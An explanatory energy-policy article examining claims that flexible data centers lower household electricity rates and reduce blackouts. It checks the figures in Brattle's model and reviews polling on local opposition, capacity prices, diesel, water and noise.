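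*Informe del EPIC recoge las principales preocupaciones de los estadounidenses* (EcoPortal, 2026) reports that 84 percent of those polled were at least "somewhat" concerned about data centers' impact on local electricity prices, 79 percent about the water supply and 78 percent about power outages. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that a smaller majority was "extremely" or "very" concerned about electricity prices or water. In the same poll, 55 percent of adults expected data centers to be at least somewhat beneficial for technology, and 49 percent expected the same for jobs.

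Harder reports that 79 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans supported requiring data center developers to pay for the grid upgrades they need. The reported results show concerns the alliance has to address, but they do not cover flexible data centers, so it is unclear whether its proposal would ease those concerns.

### How a new customer can raise or lower everyone's rates

Much of a utility's cost is for power plants and wires it has already built. A new customer that pays more than it costs to serve helps cover that cost, which lowers everyone else's rates. But if serving the customer requires expensive new equipment, it may pay less than it costs to serve, and everyone else's rates rise.

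*The Untapped Grid* (Hledik, Lam and Peters, 2026), a report by the consultancy Brattle, gives a simplified example of each. A utility sells 13 million MWh a year to its existing customers at an average of 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. New customers then buy another 5 million MWh.

| Yearly amount | New customers are flexible | New customers are inflexible |
|---|---|---|
| New equipment and energy | $350 million | $500 million |
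| Programs that free up capacity | $30 million | None |
| Revenue from the new customers | $450 million | $450 million |
| Result | $70 million surplus | $50 million shortfall |
| Change in the average rate | Down 0.4 cents | Up 0.3 cents |

The change in the rate is the surplus or shortfall divided by all 18 million MWh. A household that uses 10,000 kWh a year would save about $39 in the flexible case and pay about $28 more in the inflexible one.

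The new customers pay 9 cents per kilowatt-hour in both cases. If the utility charged the inflexible customers 10 cents, it would collect another $50 million and nobody else's rate would rise. Regulators can therefore protect households by charging data centers, flexible or not, enough to cover the costs they add, though flexibility lowers those costs.

### Where the 3.4 percent comes from

Sivaram writes that Brattle estimates "each 10 percent gain in utilization lowers rates by about 3.4 percent". The figure comes from the same report by Hledik and colleagues, which models one hypothetical utility with a peak demand of 3,000 MW. The report adds 1,000 MW of new demand, half from large customers such as data centers and half from smaller uses such as electric cars and heat pumps.

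| | No new demand | New demand, mostly served by building | New demand, with better utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization of generating capacity | 43% | 44% | 53% |
| Average rate per kWh | 14.0 cents | 14.2 cents | 13.5 cents |
| Change in rate | | Up 1.4% | Down 3.4% |
| Utility's yearly earnings | $317 million | $435 million | $390 million |

Utilization rises from 43 to 53 percent, a gain of 10 percentage points, or 23 percent in relative terms. The confusion predates Sivaram, since Brattle's own summary calls the gain "10%". A true 10 percent gain would raise utilization only to about 47 percent, and rates would fall by about 1.5 percent if the savings were proportional.

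But the savings are not proportional, and the word "each" is misleading. In the middle column, utilization rises by a point but rates go up, because the utility has to build so much. The model covers only one step, from 43 to 53 percent, and Hledik and colleagues warn that the benefits may shrink at higher levels.

Flexible data centers also produce only part of the 3.4 percent improvement, so Sivaram cannot credit all of it to them. Half of the large customers' demand, 250 MW, needs no new infrastructure because the customers are flexible or supply themselves. The utility also develops 500 MW of smaller resources, such as home batteries, controlled car charging and energy efficiency, which count as 450 MW of generating capacity. Large customers therefore account for about 36 percent of the generating capacity that these measures replace, and none of the savings on local distribution lines.

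GridLab, a nonprofit energy group, and the Utilize Coalition paid for the study, and coalition members reviewed a draft. Those members include Google and the data center developer Verrus, according to Digital Today, and both also belong to the alliance. The coalition campaigns for state laws on grid utilization, according to Latitude Media's *Grid efficiency could save utility customers more than $110 billion*, so it had an interest in a favorable result. Hledik and colleagues do publish their assumptions. Rates still fell when they doubled the cost of the smaller resources or halved their size, but those tests all used the same hypothetical utility.

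A 3.4 percent saving would be about $48 a year for a household paying $1,400. Average US rates rose by 5.6 percent a year in the five years after 2020, according to Hledik and colleagues, so the saving would offset about seven months of increases at that pace. Most customers' bills would probably rise more slowly without their noticing why.

The earnings in the table suggest why a utility might still prefer to build new equipment. It would earn $45 million a year less with better utilization than by serving the new demand mostly with new equipment. Its return on each dollar invested would be slightly higher with better utilization, but only because shareholders in the model keep a tenth of the savings from the smaller resources. Many utilities would need a rule change to get that share.

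### What has happened to bills so far

Some evidence suggests that electricity rates can fall while demand grows. Hledik and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wiser and colleagues, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and Brattle, which found that demand grew and inflation-adjusted rates fell in 24 states between 2019 and 2024. This does not prove that the growth lowered rates, since companies may have chosen to build where power was already cheap. The period also ended before much of the current rush for grid connections.

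*Electricity Affordability and Load Growth*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, explains why the effect varies by place. New demand can lower costs where cheap supply is available and the existing grid has spare capacity. It can raise prices where supply is short or the utility has to invest heavily. The outcome also depends on how regulators design rates and divide costs.

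Supply is short in PJM, where the capacity price rose about elevenfold between 2024/25 and 2026/27. PJM's market monitor mainly blames data centers for the high prices. For a home that uses 3 kW at the regional peak, the cost of that capacity would rise from about $32 to $360 a year if its supplier passed on the full price. New power lines also add to bills, and PJM can spread part of their cost across customers far from the data centers.

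Flexible data centers could have eased the pressure on prices if PJM had not needed to buy capacity for them. When an auction is close to a shortage, even a modest fall in demand can lower the price for everyone. But in the Camus study, flexibility avoided only a small part of the new generation and storage. Hledik and colleagues also caution that capacity prices may stay high where demand is growing much faster than supply, as in PJM.

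A data center that cuts its electricity use for 88 hours a year still buys electricity in the other 8,672. If meeting that demand requires running more expensive power plants, wholesale prices rise during those hours. The data center's flexibility could therefore lower what a household pays for capacity while its electricity use raises what the household pays for energy.

### Who keeps the savings

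Suppose a flexible data center makes a $100 million power line unnecessary. If all customers would have paid for the line, they save $100 million in total. If the developer would have paid, it keeps the savings and other customers' bills stay about the same.

Most Americans want developers to pay for grid upgrades, and some of the grid operators' November filings move in that direction. The more of the cost regulators assign to developers, the less other customers gain when flexibility avoids an upgrade, which is awkward for the alliance. Those customers are still better off than if they had paid for the upgrade, but because of the payment rule rather than the data centers' flexibility.

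The alliance also wants connection charges to reflect benefits such as avoided upgrades. If a data center's flexibility avoids a $100 million line that all customers would have paid for, a $60 million credit to the data center would leave the other customers with $40 million of the savings. A $120 million credit would leave them $20 million worse off, so regulators need a public estimate of what the line would have cost.

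Sivaram replies, according to Harder, that flexible data centers avoid costly infrastructure and bring in revenue that can support other electricity users. This works if the data center pays more than the full cost of serving it. Outsiders can't check whether Google's Indiana contract meets that condition because its key terms are secret.

Secrecy may itself turn people against a project. Morning Consult polled 2,202 registered voters in July 2026 for the advocacy group ARI, which published the results as *Data Center National Polling* (2026). Data center deals made without public input worried 77 percent of respondents, the same share as higher bills, and 74 percent supported requiring large data centers to disclose how much electricity they use. A utility could publish its flexible contract to help convince residents that the arrangement saves them money.

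### Fewer blackouts than what?

Suppose a region has 10,000 MW of supply on a very hot afternoon and its existing customers want 10,200 MW, leaving it 200 MW short. The table shows what happens when a 300 MW data center joins the grid.

| What the data center does | Regional shortage |
|---|---|
| Draws its full 300 MW | 500 MW |
| Cuts its draw by 25% | 425 MW |
| Cuts its draw completely | 200 MW |
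| Cuts completely and sends 100 MW to the grid | 100 MW |

A flexible data center adds less to the shortage than an inflexible one, which may be what Sivaram means. A new site still makes the shortage worse than if it had not been built, unless it can cut its draw completely, and it eases the shortage only if it sends power to the grid. The claim is stronger for existing data centers that become flexible, because the region already supplies them.

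A busier grid is also harder to maintain. Hledik and colleagues note that local equipment needs periods of low demand to cool, and that utilities need spare capacity to take equipment out of service for maintenance. If data centers fill most of the low-demand hours in spring and fall, utilities will have fewer chances for this maintenance before the summer.

A promise to cut demand during shortages does not prevent sudden disconnections like those of July 2026 either.

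### If easier connections bring more data centers

Greenbaum raises the possibility that companies will build many more data centers if flexibility makes them easier and cheaper to connect. Their combined demand could then outweigh the savings at each site.

Take ten inflexible data centers that draw 100 MW each, or 1,000 MW at the regional peak. If each could cut its draw by 25 percent, they would need only 750 MW. But if the faster connections led companies to build 15 instead of ten, the peak would rise to 1,125 MW even with every site keeping its promise. For any given cut, the break-even point is:

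Growth that cancels the benefit = 1 ÷ (1 − share cut) − 1

If data centers cut their draw by 25 percent at the peak, a third more of them would cancel the benefit, while with a 50 percent cut their number would have to double. Sites that can cut their draw completely would never add to the peak, but as their number grew, they would still use more energy, water and land over the year.

This growth is part of what the alliance wants. The 100 GW that Sivaram hopes to unlock would serve new data centers, and Harder lists more AI infrastructure among the alliance's aims. Ramakrishnan and Sanders report that about six in ten Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, want to limit the number of new data centers. Many of them would see faster connections as a reason to oppose the proposal.

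The alliance does not appear to have answered this objection directly. It could reply, as its argument about off-grid campuses suggests, that developers who cannot get a grid connection will build anyway, with their own power plants. Some will, and a neighbor may prefer a flexible site on the grid to one with gas engines running all year. But other projects would move abroad, wait or never get built. Nobody seems to have estimated how many projects faster connections would add, so it is hard to say whether growth would cancel the benefit in a particular region. A state could limit the risk by capping the megawatts of flexible connections in each area.

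### Diesel exhaust, water and noise

Flexibility could make local air worse. A 100 MW data center that ran on diesel generators for 88 hours a year would generate 8,800 MWh and burn about 600,000 gallons of fuel, at roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour. Many of those hours could fall on hot, still afternoons, when smog tends to be worst.

A developer who already owns the generators would have good reason to use them if cuts are rare, and a rule that measured only power at the meter would not account for the exhaust. Regulators could keep the rule open to all technologies and still limit pollution, for example by capping generator hours or requiring exhaust controls. The alliance does not appear to have taken a public position on such limits.

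Flexibility makes little difference to a data center's water use over a year. A site that runs 0.5 percent less computing needs about 0.5 percent less cooling, and one that switches to generators may save no cooling water because its computers keep running. Greenbaum suggests that flexible data centers could leave more clean water for others. This is most plausible during a heat wave, when a 25 percent cut in computing could noticeably reduce a site's water demand for a few hours. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, told Ramakrishnan and Sanders that data centers' water use is "nationally modest but potentially locally decisive". A town with a small reservoir would need a limit on the data center's water use, regardless of the terms of its power contract.

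Noise and land use may get slightly worse. The cooling fans run almost every hour of the year, and batteries or extra generators take up more space. More people are also likely to live near a data center for the first time. Ramakrishnan and Sanders cite a Pew analysis that found 87 percent of existing data centers are in urban areas, while companies plan to build most new ones in rural areas.

### Would flexibility win over the neighbors?

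Opposition to local data centers grew quickly in 2026. In a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, 61 percent opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49 percent in February and March, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Only 14 percent supported them. In May, Gallup asked specifically about AI data centers, and seven in ten respondents opposed having one in their area, according to Jones's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026).

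Kennedy (2026), in *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, found that many people were unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them. The issue has become more partisan, according to Long and Blaeser (2026), in *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds*. In the Annenberg survey, however, majorities of Democrats (69 percent), Republicans (54 percent) and independents (53 percent) opposed local projects. Even frequent AI users were about as opposed as everyone else.

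#### Bills or quality of life

If higher bills are the main reason for this opposition, the alliance has something to offer. In a poll reported by Issues & Insights (2026), 37 percent chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about a large data center nearby, and another 21 percent chose greater demand on the grid.

By contrast, *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, reports that beliefs about quality of life were nearly three times as important as any other factor in predicting support for a data center. Stephen Ansolabehere designed and analyzed the November 2025 survey, which asked 1,000 people how a large facility would affect local electricity prices, pollution, jobs, economic growth and quality of life.

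People who thought a data center would lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support one than people who thought it would raise them. Once Ansolabehere accounted for the other beliefs, the gap shrank by about half, to roughly 18 points. That would still be a large effect if the alliance could change people's minds about prices, but only 8 percent expected a data center to lower them, and 66 percent expected it to raise them.

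The quality-of-life result should be treated with some caution because the term is so broad that people who oppose a data center for any reason, including their bills, may also say it would make their community worse to live in. The survey also predates the sharp rise in opposition. Support then averaged 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost exactly neutral. The two polls are compatible if people name bills when they have to choose one concern, but base their support for a project on a broader impression of what living near it would be like.

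#### A hard message to sell

Sivaram admitted to Harder that flexible data centers are "a wonky topic". A simpler message may be more popular. The Rainey Center, a policy group, tested arguments for data centers and found net support of 37 percent for the argument that new data centers recycle water and bring their own power instead of drawing from the grid. Arguments about property taxes and jobs scored slightly lower.

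The part of that message about power is nearly the opposite of the alliance's case, since Sivaram argues that off-grid campuses raise costs for everyone else. It is easier to explain to residents why they should welcome a data center that does not use their grid than one that uses it for more than 8,600 hours a year and cuts back for the rest. The part about water addresses a concern that power flexibility barely affects.

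#### What states and communities have done

The Annenberg Center reports protests against data centers in dozens of states, and says New York and Texas have paused permits for large ones. The Texas audit covers more than energy, so a promise to cut power demand could resolve only part of it.

It is unclear whether any community has accepted a data center because it was flexible. The closest thing to a test may be Google's planned campus in Van Buren Township, Michigan, which won local approval after Google promised to cut demand there. That promise may have persuaded local officials, but so may the planned batteries and renewable power, or something else.

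Santa Clara would be a good place to test whether savings on electricity bills make residents more willing to accept data centers. The city owns its utility, so residents could benefit directly if flexible data centers paid more toward the grid without requiring new lines. The city could publish how much the Emerald AI pilot saves, pass the savings on as a separate credit on household bills, and ask residents whether they would accept another data center on the same terms.
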